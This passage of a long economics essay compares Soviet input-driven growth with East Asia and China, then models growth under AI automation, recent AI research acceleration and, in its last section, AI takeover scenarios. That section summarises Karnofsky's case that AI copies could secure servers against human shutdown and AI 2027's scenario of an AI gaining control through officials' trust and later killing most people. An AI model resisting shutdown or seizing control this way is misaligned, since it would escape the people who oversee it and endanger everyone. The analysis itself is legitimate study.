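|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| Singapore | −0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| South Korea | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.1 |
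| Taiwan | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.4 to 3.9 |

Hsieh concluded that Singapore's national accounts overstated investment. Young replied that Hsieh had ignored changes in taxes and made calculation errors, and that after corrections both methods gave very low TFP growth for Singapore. Hsieh answered that taxes could not explain such a large gap.

Fernald and Neiman (2006) argue more convincingly in *Measuring the Miracle* that both sets of figures were roughly right but covered different firms. Singapore's government gave tax breaks, subsidies and cheap capital to favored companies, many of them foreign. These companies made large profits, which shrank over time. Market interest rates reflect what other firms paid for capital. The favored firms' output grew by nearly 10 percent a year while their technology got sharply worse, and the other firms' output grew by about 6 percent a year while their technology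 improved. Across the whole economy, technical progress was slightly negative, so Krugman was probably right about Singapore. He was less clearly right about Taiwan, where most of the gap between Young's and Hsieh's estimates comes from their wage data.

Singapore therefore shows that an economy can have no TFP growth for a generation without stagnating. Fernald and Neiman discuss one possible reason, the economist Jaume Ventura's argument that foreign trade can hold off diminishing returns. If a country has more machines than its shirt factories can use, it can move workers into chemical plants, which need far more equipment per worker, and sell the chemicals abroad. A closed economy that did this would soon have more chemicals than it needed. Production in most of the four Asian economies did shift steadily toward industries that use a lot of capital. The Soviet Union could do much less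 of this, because its manufactured goods sold poorly abroad.

### New technology inside new machines

Another group of critics rejected the split between capital and technology. When a factory replaces a loom from 1965 with one from 1985, it buys capital and a better design at once. Growth accounting may credit much of the gain to capital, although adding a second 1965 loom would have achieved far less. According to Felipe and McCombie, the economists Richard Nelson and Howard Pack argued that the hard part of East Asian growth was learning to use foreign technology well, and that this learning required investment. Felipe and McCombie go further and reject growth accounting altogether.

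Nelson and Pack's criticism also applies to the arithmetic. Between the late 1960s and the late 1980s, South Korea's capital grew about 7 percentage points a year faster than its labor, as fast as Soviet capital per worker grew in the 1950s. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.4 and neutral technical progress, that would have cut capital's share of Korean income from 0.33 to about 0.05, but in Young's figures it was still 0.29. Either capital replaced labor much more easily in South Korea than an elasticity of 0.4 implies, or technical progress saved labor fast enough to keep new machines profitable.

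If progress saved labor, ordinary growth accounting gives capital too much weight and understates TFP growth. Felipe and McCombie recalculated TFP growth over a 20-year period with an elasticity of 0.6, which raised the estimates from 1.6 to 2.3 percent a year in South Korea and from 0.1 to 0.7 percent in Singapore. The correction also raised the estimates for rich countries, so the Asian economies did not look better by comparison.

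These criticisms apply to the Soviet estimates as well, since Soviet factories also bought new machines and growth accounting may have credited some of the machines' technology to capital. But the same method, with the same faults, gives much lower TFP growth for the Soviet Union after 1960 than for South Korea or Taiwan. Korean capital also grew 7 percentage points a year faster than labor for two decades and still earned a substantial share of income, which supports Kontorovich's view that Soviet investment failed because the new equipment saved too little labor.

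### What happened after 1997

A currency crisis hit much of East Asia in 1997 and seemed to confirm Krugman's prediction, although he said his argument had nothing to do with what caused the crisis. Yasuba (2001), in *Beyond Krugman's Myth of Asia's Miracle*, judged that most of the region's growth had been sustainable. He argued that employment had risen largely because a growing share of people were of working age, not because of unusual sacrifice, and that diminishing returns were still some way off.

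South Korea and Taiwan did slow down. South Korea's output grew by about 8.5 percent a year between 1966 and 1990, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 2.5 percent for 2024 (*The Korea Times*, 2024). Taiwan grew at a similar rate in the earlier period, and its central bank forecast 4.55 percent for 2025 (*Taipei Times*, 2025). Advanced economies as a group grew by 1.8 percent in 2024 and 1.9 percent in 2025 (IMF, *World Economic Outlook*, 2026).

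South Korea's growth rate fell by more percentage points than the Soviet rate did, but the country was much richer by the time it slowed. Soviet output per head never got much above a third of the American level. Adjusted for price differences, output per head in 2024 was $79,031 in Taiwan, $62,960 in South Korea and $53,059 in Japan. At market exchange rates, Taiwan's was about $38,000 in 2025.

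Southeast Asia relied on inputs even more heavily than the Soviet Union. *ASEAN's Regional Growth Account* (Nomura 2026) estimates that output in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose members include Singapore, Indonesia and Vietnam, grew by 5.3 percent a year between 1970 and 2024. Capital supplied 3.1 percentage points of this, labor 1.6 and TFP only 0.5, or about a tenth. In Ofer's figures, TFP supplied about a quarter of Soviet growth from 1928 to 1985. The two calculations treat capital and education differently, so the shares are not exactly comparable.

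Southeast Asia's labor input was growing throughout, however, and incomes in most of the region are still well below those in rich countries. Its record shows that growth from inputs can last more than fifty years while labor is plentiful, but not what happens when the workforce stops growing. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence on that, since their economies kept growing after most of their farm workers had left the land.

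### The worldwide slowdown after 1973

Many countries grew more slowly after 1973, so the Soviet system should not be blamed for the whole Soviet slowdown. Krugman reports that Japan's growth in output per head fell from 7.7 percent a year in 1963–73 to 3.0 percent in 1973–92. That is a fall of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the Soviet Union between 1964–73 and 1973–82. But Japan's output per head still rose from 55 percent of the American level in 1973 to 83 percent in 1992, while the Soviet Union fell further behind.

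Japan's record also gives some support to the view that heavy investment was to blame for the Soviet slowdown. In the early 1990s Japanese economists thought their country could sustain growth of at most 3 percent a year, even though it invested nearly twice as large a share of output as the United States. Diminishing returns had evidently set in, but at a much higher income than in the Soviet Union.

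Harrison's comparison with Western Europe gives a rough estimate of how much of the slowdown was shared. Soviet output per head kept pace with Western Europe's until 1973, then dropped from half of the Western European level to 41 percent of it, which means it grew about 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly. Soviet growth had fallen by 2.6 points, so a little over half of the fall matched a slowdown in Western Europe, and the rest was specific to the Soviet Union.

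The part of the slowdown that the Soviet Union shared with other countries may not have had a shared cause. Higher oil prices hurt Japan and Western Europe but helped the Soviet Union. Slower progress at the technology frontier would have left less to copy, but only gradually. In the earlier formula for copying, if a country is at 40 percent of the frontier level, a one-point drop in the frontier's growth lowers the country's growth by only about 0.2 points after ten years. Some of the overlap in timing may therefore be coincidence, and causes specific to the Soviet Union probably explain more of its slowdown than a comparison with Western Europe suggests.

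### China

China is a useful comparison because it gave up most of its Soviet-style planning while the Communist Party stayed in power. Investment rose from 30 percent of output in 1970–75 to nearly 50 percent in 2005, far above the highest Soviet share. Popov puts growth at close to 10 percent a year for nearly three decades after 1978.

Estimates of China's productivity growth before and after 1978 differ sharply. Gregory Chow fitted Cobb-Douglas functions to five sectors for 1952–80 and found no technical progress in any of them. In a 2005 survey, Olivier Blanchard and Francesco Giavazzi put TFP growth since the reforms at about 3 percent a year and found that it had slowed markedly in the latest years. Felipe and McCombie reproduce both results and criticize Chow for leaving out 1958–69, when the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution disrupted production. Output in 1962 was 64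 percent of its 1959 level.

The estimates for China disagree partly because they start from different years. A calculation that starts in 1978 counts the recovery from the Cultural Revolution as productivity growth. Krugman noted that starting in 1964 makes China look like the smaller Asian economies, with modest efficiency gains and most growth coming from inputs. He suggested that some of the gain after 1978 was a one-time recovery and the rest a lasting trend.

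Estimates of TFP growth also depend heavily on capital's share of income when capital grows this fast. Suppose output grows by 9.5 percent a year, capital by 11 percent and labor by 1 percent. With a capital share of 0.4, TFP grows by 4.5 percent, but with a share of 0.6 it grows by only 2.5 percent. Economists disagree about what a low figure would mean. Blanchard and Giavazzi thought technology was clearly improving in China, and that badly directed investment was hiding part of the gain. Poor statistics add to the uncertainty. In the early 1990s, official figures overstated foreign investment by as much as six times.

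China was still growing quickly in late 2025, at an annualized rate of 6.1 percent in the fourth quarter, though the IMF attributes this to strong exports, which made up for weak demand at home. This is consistent with Ventura's argument that trade can absorb the output of a fast-growing capital stock. China may find this harder to sustain than Singapore did, because its exports are large enough to push down world prices.

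China's record makes it hard to blame either one-party rule or a high investment share for the Soviet stagnation. Central planning is a more likely cause, since growth sped up when China dismantled most of it. But China also opened to foreign trade, had hundreds of millions of farm workers to move into industry, and was much further behind the technology frontier than the Soviet Union was in 1970. Revised figures for Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland show TFP still growing under planning into the 1980s, which suggests that planning did not always stop productivity growth. Heavy investment alone did not cause the Soviet stagnation, and the strongest candidate for the further cause is a planning system that kept adding machines without saving enough labor and had few foreign buyers for their output.

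## What changes when workers can be manufactured: AI and growth theory

Soviet planners could order more machines but not more workers. Once nearly every adult had a job, each new machine added less output than the one before. If AI systems and robots can do the work that people do, the limit on labor may disappear, because an economy could manufacture workers. Labor would then be another form of capital, and growth from added inputs could continue without any innovation until something else became scarce.

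### Growth when factories can build workers

In the tailors' workshop, thirty extra sewing machines raised output only from 100 shirts a day to 174, because there was no one left to hire. Suppose the owner can buy a robot that sews as well as a tailor and costs as much as a sewing machine. The same money would buy fifteen robots and fifteen machines, raising output to 250 shirts a day. The next thirty purchases, split the same way, would add another 150 shirts, and so would the thirty after that.

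The Cobb-Douglas formula gives the same result for a whole economy. Let *K* be machines and *M* robots, each of which replaces one worker:

*Y = A × K^α × M^(1−α)*

Let *Z* be the total of machines and robots, and suppose a fixed share *k* of it is machines. Then *K = k × Z* and *M = (1−k) × Z*. Because the exponents add up to 1, the formula becomes:

*Y = A × k^α × (1−k)^(1−α) × Z = B × Z*

Output is now proportional to capital. *B*, the output from each unit of capital, stays the same however much capital there is. If the economy invests a share *s* of its output, and a share *δ* (delta) of its capital wears out each year, then:

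*growth of output = s × B − δ*

For example, an economy with 1,000 units of capital and a *B* of 0.4 produces 400 units of output. It invests 30 percent of that, or 120, and 50 units of capital wear out. The next year it has 1,070 units of capital and produces 428, or 7 percent more. It then invests 128, loses 54 and grows by 7 percent again. At that rate output doubles about every ten years, with no improvement in technology.

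If the same economy had a fixed human workforce and a capital share of 0.4, its output would grow by 2.8 percent in the first year and more slowly each year after that. Growth would stop when capital reached 4.3 times its starting level and output only 1.8 times, because all investment would then go to replacing worn-out machines.

The elasticity of substitution matters much less when workers can be manufactured. Doubling both machines and robots doubles output even if neither can replace the other, so the Soviet Union could have put its idle machines to use by building more robots, had it been able to make them.

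The result depends on what robots cost. If a robot cost ten times as much as a machine, *B* would fall to about 0.1. Investing 30 percent of output would then add 3 percent to the capital stock each year while 5 percent wore out, so robots could not sustain growth by themselves. Innovation also has a larger effect than it does with a fixed workforce. A better design that raised *B* from 0.4 to 0.5 would permanently raise growth from 7 to 10 percent a year, whereas with a fixed workforce it would raise output but not its long-run growth rate.

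### Land, energy and chips

Robots and machines also need land, energy and materials, and an economy cannot manufacture all of these. The table shows annual output growth, in percent, as capital accumulates when the example includes a fixed natural resource with a weight of 0.1.

| Capital, relative to the start | Fixed human workforce | Robots, no fixed resource | Robots, fixed resource |
|---|---|---|---|
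| 1 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | never reached | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| 100 | never reached | 7.0 | 2.3 |

With the fixed resource, diminishing returns come back, but they take far longer to stop growth. Capital stops growing only at about 6,000 times its starting level. Growth would stop much sooner if the resource had a larger weight in production or if nothing else could replace it.

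Energy sets a more definite limit. People now use about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much from the sun. If energy use grew in step with output, it would reach that level in about 130 years at 7 percent annual growth, or in 13 years if the economy doubled every year. The planet would become dangerously hot well before then.

Some researchers think an economy could double in size every year. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview published by the research group Forethought, presents the physicist Damon Binder's estimate that an economy could double roughly once a year if labor were free, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. He based the estimate on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. He does not consider scarce raw materials a hard barrier.

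Present economies are far from being able to double in a year. In the 1980s the Soviet capital stock was worth four or five years of output, so even if the country had consumed nothing, it could have expanded that stock by at most a quarter in a year. Doubling would require much more output from each unit of capital. Free labor would help, since machines could run around the clock. Binder also argues that a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure, since a building that lasts fifty years is poor value if the economy will outgrow it in three.

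Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect growth to speed up in three stages. First AI systems direct human workers, then robot factories build more robot factories without human labor, and finally production shifts to nanotechnology. They think the amount of physical labor could eventually double in days. They call their paper a rough research note, and the later stages depend on machines that nobody has built. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was. That criticism seems right, because Binder's calculation assumes free labor, which is the hardest part to achieve.

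The formula also leaves out the time it takes to build things. A handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips, and a new one takes years to complete. *GATE*, a model of AI automation from the research organization Epoch AI (2025), accounts for this with adjustment costs, which make investment more expensive when it happens faster. It combines models of how compute (the hardware and running time behind AI systems) produces more capable AI, how that AI automates work, and how the economy grows. Users can change its assumptions in an online version. Because the results depend on those assumptions, *GATE* is better suited to comparing scenarios than to forecasting.

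### Tasks that only people can do

The argument so far assumes that a robot can do everything a worker does. If people remain necessary for some tasks, the Soviet ceiling can return. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) treats AI as the latest step in a process of automation that began with textile looms and steam engines. In its models, machines take over tasks one after another, and a CES formula combines the tasks into output.

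A simple version has ten equally important tasks and ten workers, one per task. Output starts at 1, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. When machines take over some tasks, all ten workers move to the remaining ones. The table shows output for different amounts of machine work, with one worker's original contribution as the unit.

| Machine work on each automated task | Output, 5 of 10 tasks automated | Output, 9 of 10 tasks automated |
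|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 92 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 |

With half the tasks automated, unlimited machine work can only quadruple output. For any elasticity σ below 1, the ceiling as a multiple of starting output is:

*ceiling = h^(−1/(1−σ))*

Here *h* is the share of tasks that still need people. If σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, because more of everything else can make up for a shortage of human work.

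As machine work becomes plentiful, the human tasks also make up more of the value of the economy's output. With nine tasks automated and 1,000 units of machine work on each, the tenth task accounts for 92 percent of that value. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967. Industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving ones grow. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend more on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" than on what an economy does well.

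Automating more tasks raises the ceiling. If *h* falls by 5 percent a year and σ is 0.5, the ceiling rises by about 11 percent a year. Long-run growth in an economy with plenty of robots would still depend on innovation, in the form of machines that can do new tasks. Only complete automation of the essential tasks would end that dependence.

Coey (2025) objects that production functions can change. When one sector becomes far more productive than another, replacing the slower sector's output becomes very profitable. Coey admits that computer code cannot substitute for a house, but expects more sectors to be replaceable than people assume. South Korea's record supports this, since its new machines stayed profitable despite rapid capital growth. But the Soviet case shows that a labor shortage alone does not produce labor-saving machines, because someone has to gain from developing them.

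### Research as a form of production

Economists can treat innovation itself as something that an economy produces from inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula of this kind for AI research:

*yearly gain in A = θ × A^φ × R^λ*

*A* is now the quality of AI algorithms, or how much useful work an AI system does with a given amount of compute, and *R* is research effort. The constant *θ* (theta) sets the scale. *λ* (lambda, here unrelated to the planners' targets) is at most 1, since researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work. *φ* (phi) measures how earlier discoveries affect later ones. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

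*growth of A = θ × A^(φ−1) × R^λ*

If *φ* is below 1, the growth rate falls as *A* rises unless research effort also rises. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find. With *φ* at 0.5 and *λ* at 0.75, research effort must rise by 59 percent each time *A* doubles to keep the growth rate steady.

When the researchers are AIs, better algorithms also increase their number. Each time *A* doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, so research effort rises by 100 percent. Steady growth needs only 59 percent more effort per doubling, so progress speeds up. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 10.1 and the one after that 8.5. If *φ* is 0, steady growth needs 152 percent more effort per doubling, but the extra copies still add only 100 percent, so the doublings take 12, then 14.3, then 17 months.

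Progress therefore speeds up if:

*r = λ / (1−φ) > 1*

In the first case *r* is 1.5, and the formula predicts an infinite number of doublings in a little over six years. That cannot happen, so some limit that the formula leaves out would have to stop the doublings. The formula can still show whether progress would speed up or slow down at the start.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. An intelligence explosion means self-accelerating progress in AI. The estimates use limited data and simplified models, and they come from a period when people did the research.

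The formula makes extensive and intensive growth harder to tell apart. Better algorithms get more from each unit of compute, which is intensive growth, but they come from adding researchers, and growth from adding workers is extensive. An AI company also has fewer obstacles to adopting new ideas than Soviet industry had, since the people who discover a better training method usually work for the firm that will use it.

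### Whether compute can replace researchers

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore model research effort as a CES combination of compute and labor, including the work of AI researchers. *γ* (gamma) is the weight of compute in research. They hold compute fixed to see whether better software alone could cause an explosion. The last column applies their conditions to the example above, with *φ* at 0.5, *λ* at 0.75 and *γ* at 0.45.

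| Elasticity between compute and labor | Condition for explosive growth | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5, not met |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1−γ) × λ > 1 | 0.91, not met |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.25, met |

If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research effort, just as a fixed number of tailors limits how many shirts can be made. A billion AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Explosive growth would then need *φ* above 1, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible because a constant number of human researchers would then also cause an explosion.

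They estimated the elasticity from how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute, using figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. The price of compute fell sharply, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means that compute and labor replace each other easily.

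The second version of the estimate assumes that researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies did not replace them with labor. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

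The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments, which would put research compute above training compute. If the true ratio were constant, getting its value wrong would matter little, but if it changed over time, both estimates would be distorted. The distortion would be larger in the second version, because assuming a constant ratio there amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

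Weitzman and his critics had much the same problem with Soviet industry, where capital per worker rose every decade, so economists could not separate falling returns from slowing technology. In AI, compute got cheaper while models got larger. The elasticity is high if companies bought more compute because it was cheap, and low if they bought it because larger models required it. Whitfill and Wu had the prices that Soviet accounts lacked, but prices do not identify the elasticity when the need for one input may be rising for technical reasons.

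Other models include more possible bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers shortages of human labor, data, and compute for experiments, training and running AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the task argument to research. Better AI does more work per unit of compute and also shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do, which raises the ceiling. The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments, so it shows only whether human tasks would stop an intelligence explosion.

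### AI progress in 2026

Both the inputs to AI and the efficiency of AI research are rising. Large technology companies steeply increased their data center spending in 2025 and again in 2026. AI companies also spend heavily on AI for their own staff. Fortune (2026) reported that the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the figure at $2,400 at list prices.

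The most detailed evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

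METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but research compute is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a Cobb-Douglas formula with a weight of 0.55 on research labor and 0.45 on research compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that compute separately lowers AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. For example, if labor and compute both double, progress doubles, but labor accounts for only 55 percent of the gain.

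Gomulka and Schaffer made a similar point about Soviet growth. If the company bought the extra compute because of AI assistance, one could also credit AI with the compute's contribution. Tadepalli's figure is more useful for predicting what would happen if a regulator limited research compute, while METR's is closer to the full effect of AI, including the investment it encourages.

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on a similar distinction. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it applies when progress is twice as fast as the best earlier rate and the cause is plausibly AI rather than more compute or other inputs. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A few days later, the company said it had met it, based on what it expected from future models.

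Another measure is pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained to act as an assistant. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

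Recovery may explain part of this, as it may explain Soviet growth in the 1950s. In *gw's Shortform*, the online commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research and unused compute it had accumulated all at once. If so, the rate since February is a poor guide to the future. The data start at GPT-3.5 and include only 13 models, so they cannot yet rule this out.

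Loss also does not measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from success and failure on tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Because loss measures output, it falls when a company uses more compute as well as when it uses compute better, so a faster fall does not by itself show intensive growth.

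OpenAI's figures on research tasks are more direct evidence of the share of work that still needs people. In October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at checking training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the six months to September, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

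If AI could do 46 percent of all research tasks and σ were 0.5, the ceiling formula would allow at most 3.4 times as much research effort with the same staff. The true share is probably lower, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Those tasks may take up little of a researcher's day, but the ceiling depends on how long people keep doing them.

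## Whether an AI takeover would depend on mobilization or invention

AI systems that tried to take control from people could rely on numbers, much as the Soviet state did when it moved millions of workers into new factories, or on inventions that people could not match. Writers on AI takeover disagree about which would matter more, and some doubt that either could come quickly. Most leave aside whether AI systems would ever try. Few mention the Soviet economy, and those who do are mainly interested in innovation or the size of firms, so applying the Soviet record to a takeover requires some inference.

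### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, that AI systems working together against humanity could have the numbers and resources to win, even if each could do only what a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more compute than running it. He estimated that the hardware used to train the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

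The size of this population depends on how much compute each copy needs. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from Binder's 2026 series on automated economies, provides figures for a rough cost estimate. Its central estimate is that matching a human brain takes a million billion calculations per second. A server that does thirty times as many costs about $425,000, including its share of the data center. A hundred million copies would then need about 3.3 million servers, or $1.4 trillion. The brain estimate is very uncertain, though. If each copy needed a hundred times as much compute, which is within the range Binder cites, the same population would cost more than the world produces in a year.

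People could also switch the servers off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he thinks a large population of AIs could probably secure some servers against shutdown, especially if AIs already did much of the world's work. His account of how they might do this, which he calls speculative, is the weakest step in his argument. His case relies on invention as well as numbers, since his AIs also do research on computing and weapons.

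Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, relies more completely on quantity, although he is writing about rivalry between states. He holds technology fixed and argues that an economy able to build its own workers "needs no new ideas" to grow. Such an economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, and if it doubled every year, a two-year head start would give it four times its rival's output.

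The advantage would be much smaller at first. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder finds that the American economy makes too few machines and too little metal to start growing at that rate. Energy output, which he considers the best single measure of the economy's physical size, would take 4.3 years to double at today's working hours and 1.9 years to double again. A two-year lead at the start would therefore amount to less than one doubling.

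*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeover scenario that uses both research and mobilization. In the version that ends in takeover, a fictional American company first uses AI to speed up AI research. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a model at about 50 times human speed. Their working time equals that of 15 million human researchers, but algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as before because experiments need compute.

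In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the factories come later, in 2028, when the United States and China set up special economic zones in which AI acts as "central planner" and most new capacity goes to building more capacity. They model this on the conversion of American industry in the Second World War. By the end of that year, the zones make a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. Binder cites an estimate by Epoch AI that production of 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year is plausible by 2030 under aggressive assumptions, so the scenario reaches that range more than a year early.

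The AI in the scenario kills most of humanity in 2030, but people probably lose their last chance to keep control in December 2027, before the zones exist. By then the AI is far better than people at AI research, and officials trust its advice. Its research ability and the officials' trust give it control, and mobilization later lets it do without people. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's authors, also says AI could attack only after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without humans. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

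### Winning by invention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of the case for invention in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Karnofsky summarizes it, an AI system does research on how to build better AI until its abilities far exceed human ones. It can then make plans that people could not think of and develop weapons that are cheap and quick to build but strong enough to defeat armies. Such a system would not need a large population or many factories at the start, because its technology would make up for the lack of them.

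This argument requires inventions far beyond ordinary industrial progress. In a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky that began in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools would make its costs so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of doing this. Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, answered that the company's work would have to be on the same order as the invention of animal brains.

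Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* describes trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs as "a dicey affair". In the chapter, "We'd Lose", they discuss whether a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. This matters because people could respond to a slow buildup of new weapons, or copy the weapons.

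The other difficulty is that an AI might start with few resources. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* illustrates this with chess. A superintelligence would beat or draw with any human in a normal game, but an ordinary player could easily beat it if it had only its king and pawns. If, as a rough rule, a side's strength is its resources multiplied by the quality of its technology, a side with 1 percent of all resources would need technology about 99 times as effective to match an opponent with the rest. Chess is a harsh example because players cannot invent new pieces, while invention elsewhere can bring unused resources into use. It still shows that intelligence alone cannot overcome every disadvantage.

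### Why neither might come quickly

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the idea of a sudden takeover. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they expect it to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares their account with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence develops in relative isolation inside a laboratory. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt them, and organizations and laws then adapt. Experience from the later steps feeds back into research, so slow adoption also slows invention.

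In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reported that about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours, an early measure of the gap between trying AI and depending on it. He also argued that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which took decades for self-driving cars.

The Soviet record partly supports this view. Soviet institutes developed methods that factories were slow to adopt, which shows that research can stay far ahead of production for decades. However, Soviet managers faced no competitors. Binder points out that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, and thinks slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most. The pace of adoption also depends on the least cautious users, who may hand important work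 to AI long before hospitals or banks do.

A further reply is that AI research may not have to wait for the rest of the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks to AI progress, such as compute, from bottlenecks to automation, such as the time it takes to build factories. If both apply at every step, the cycle is long. If a laboratory can improve its AI without waiting for factories, only the automation bottlenecks slow the takeover, and only after the AI has become very capable.

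*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, treats the speed-up from current models as one of the most disputable points. Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI now suggests a fairly large speed-up inside the laboratories, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay.

### How long mobilization has to last

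Soviet growth stayed fast for about four decades before it failed, so mobilization may be enough for a short contest even if it cannot sustain growth indefinitely. In the 1930s, mobilization raised productivity little but built much of the industry that armed the country against Germany. By the early 1980s Soviet productivity had stopped growing, yet the usual estimates of output and defense spending imply that the Soviet Union was making a larger military effort than the richer and more inventive United States.

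Growth in an economy that expands much faster than any before it is better measured in doublings than in years. Soviet capital grew elevenfold between 1950 and 1980, or about three and a half doublings. In Binder's model, energy output grows eightfold in 7.7 years, so an automated economy could match the Soviet expansion in little more than eight years.

If the economy could build its own workers, returns would fall much more slowly than in the Soviet Union, but some resources would still run short. In *Part 1*, Binder calculates that building four times today's capital stock would largely exhaust the world's oil. Switching to solar or nuclear power would let growth continue, with output doubling closer to every two years than every year. Copper mining would need about three times as much capital per ton in an economy ten times today's size, but mining is such a small part of the economy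 that this would hardly slow growth. On these figures, the economy could double several times through mobilization before it needed better technology.

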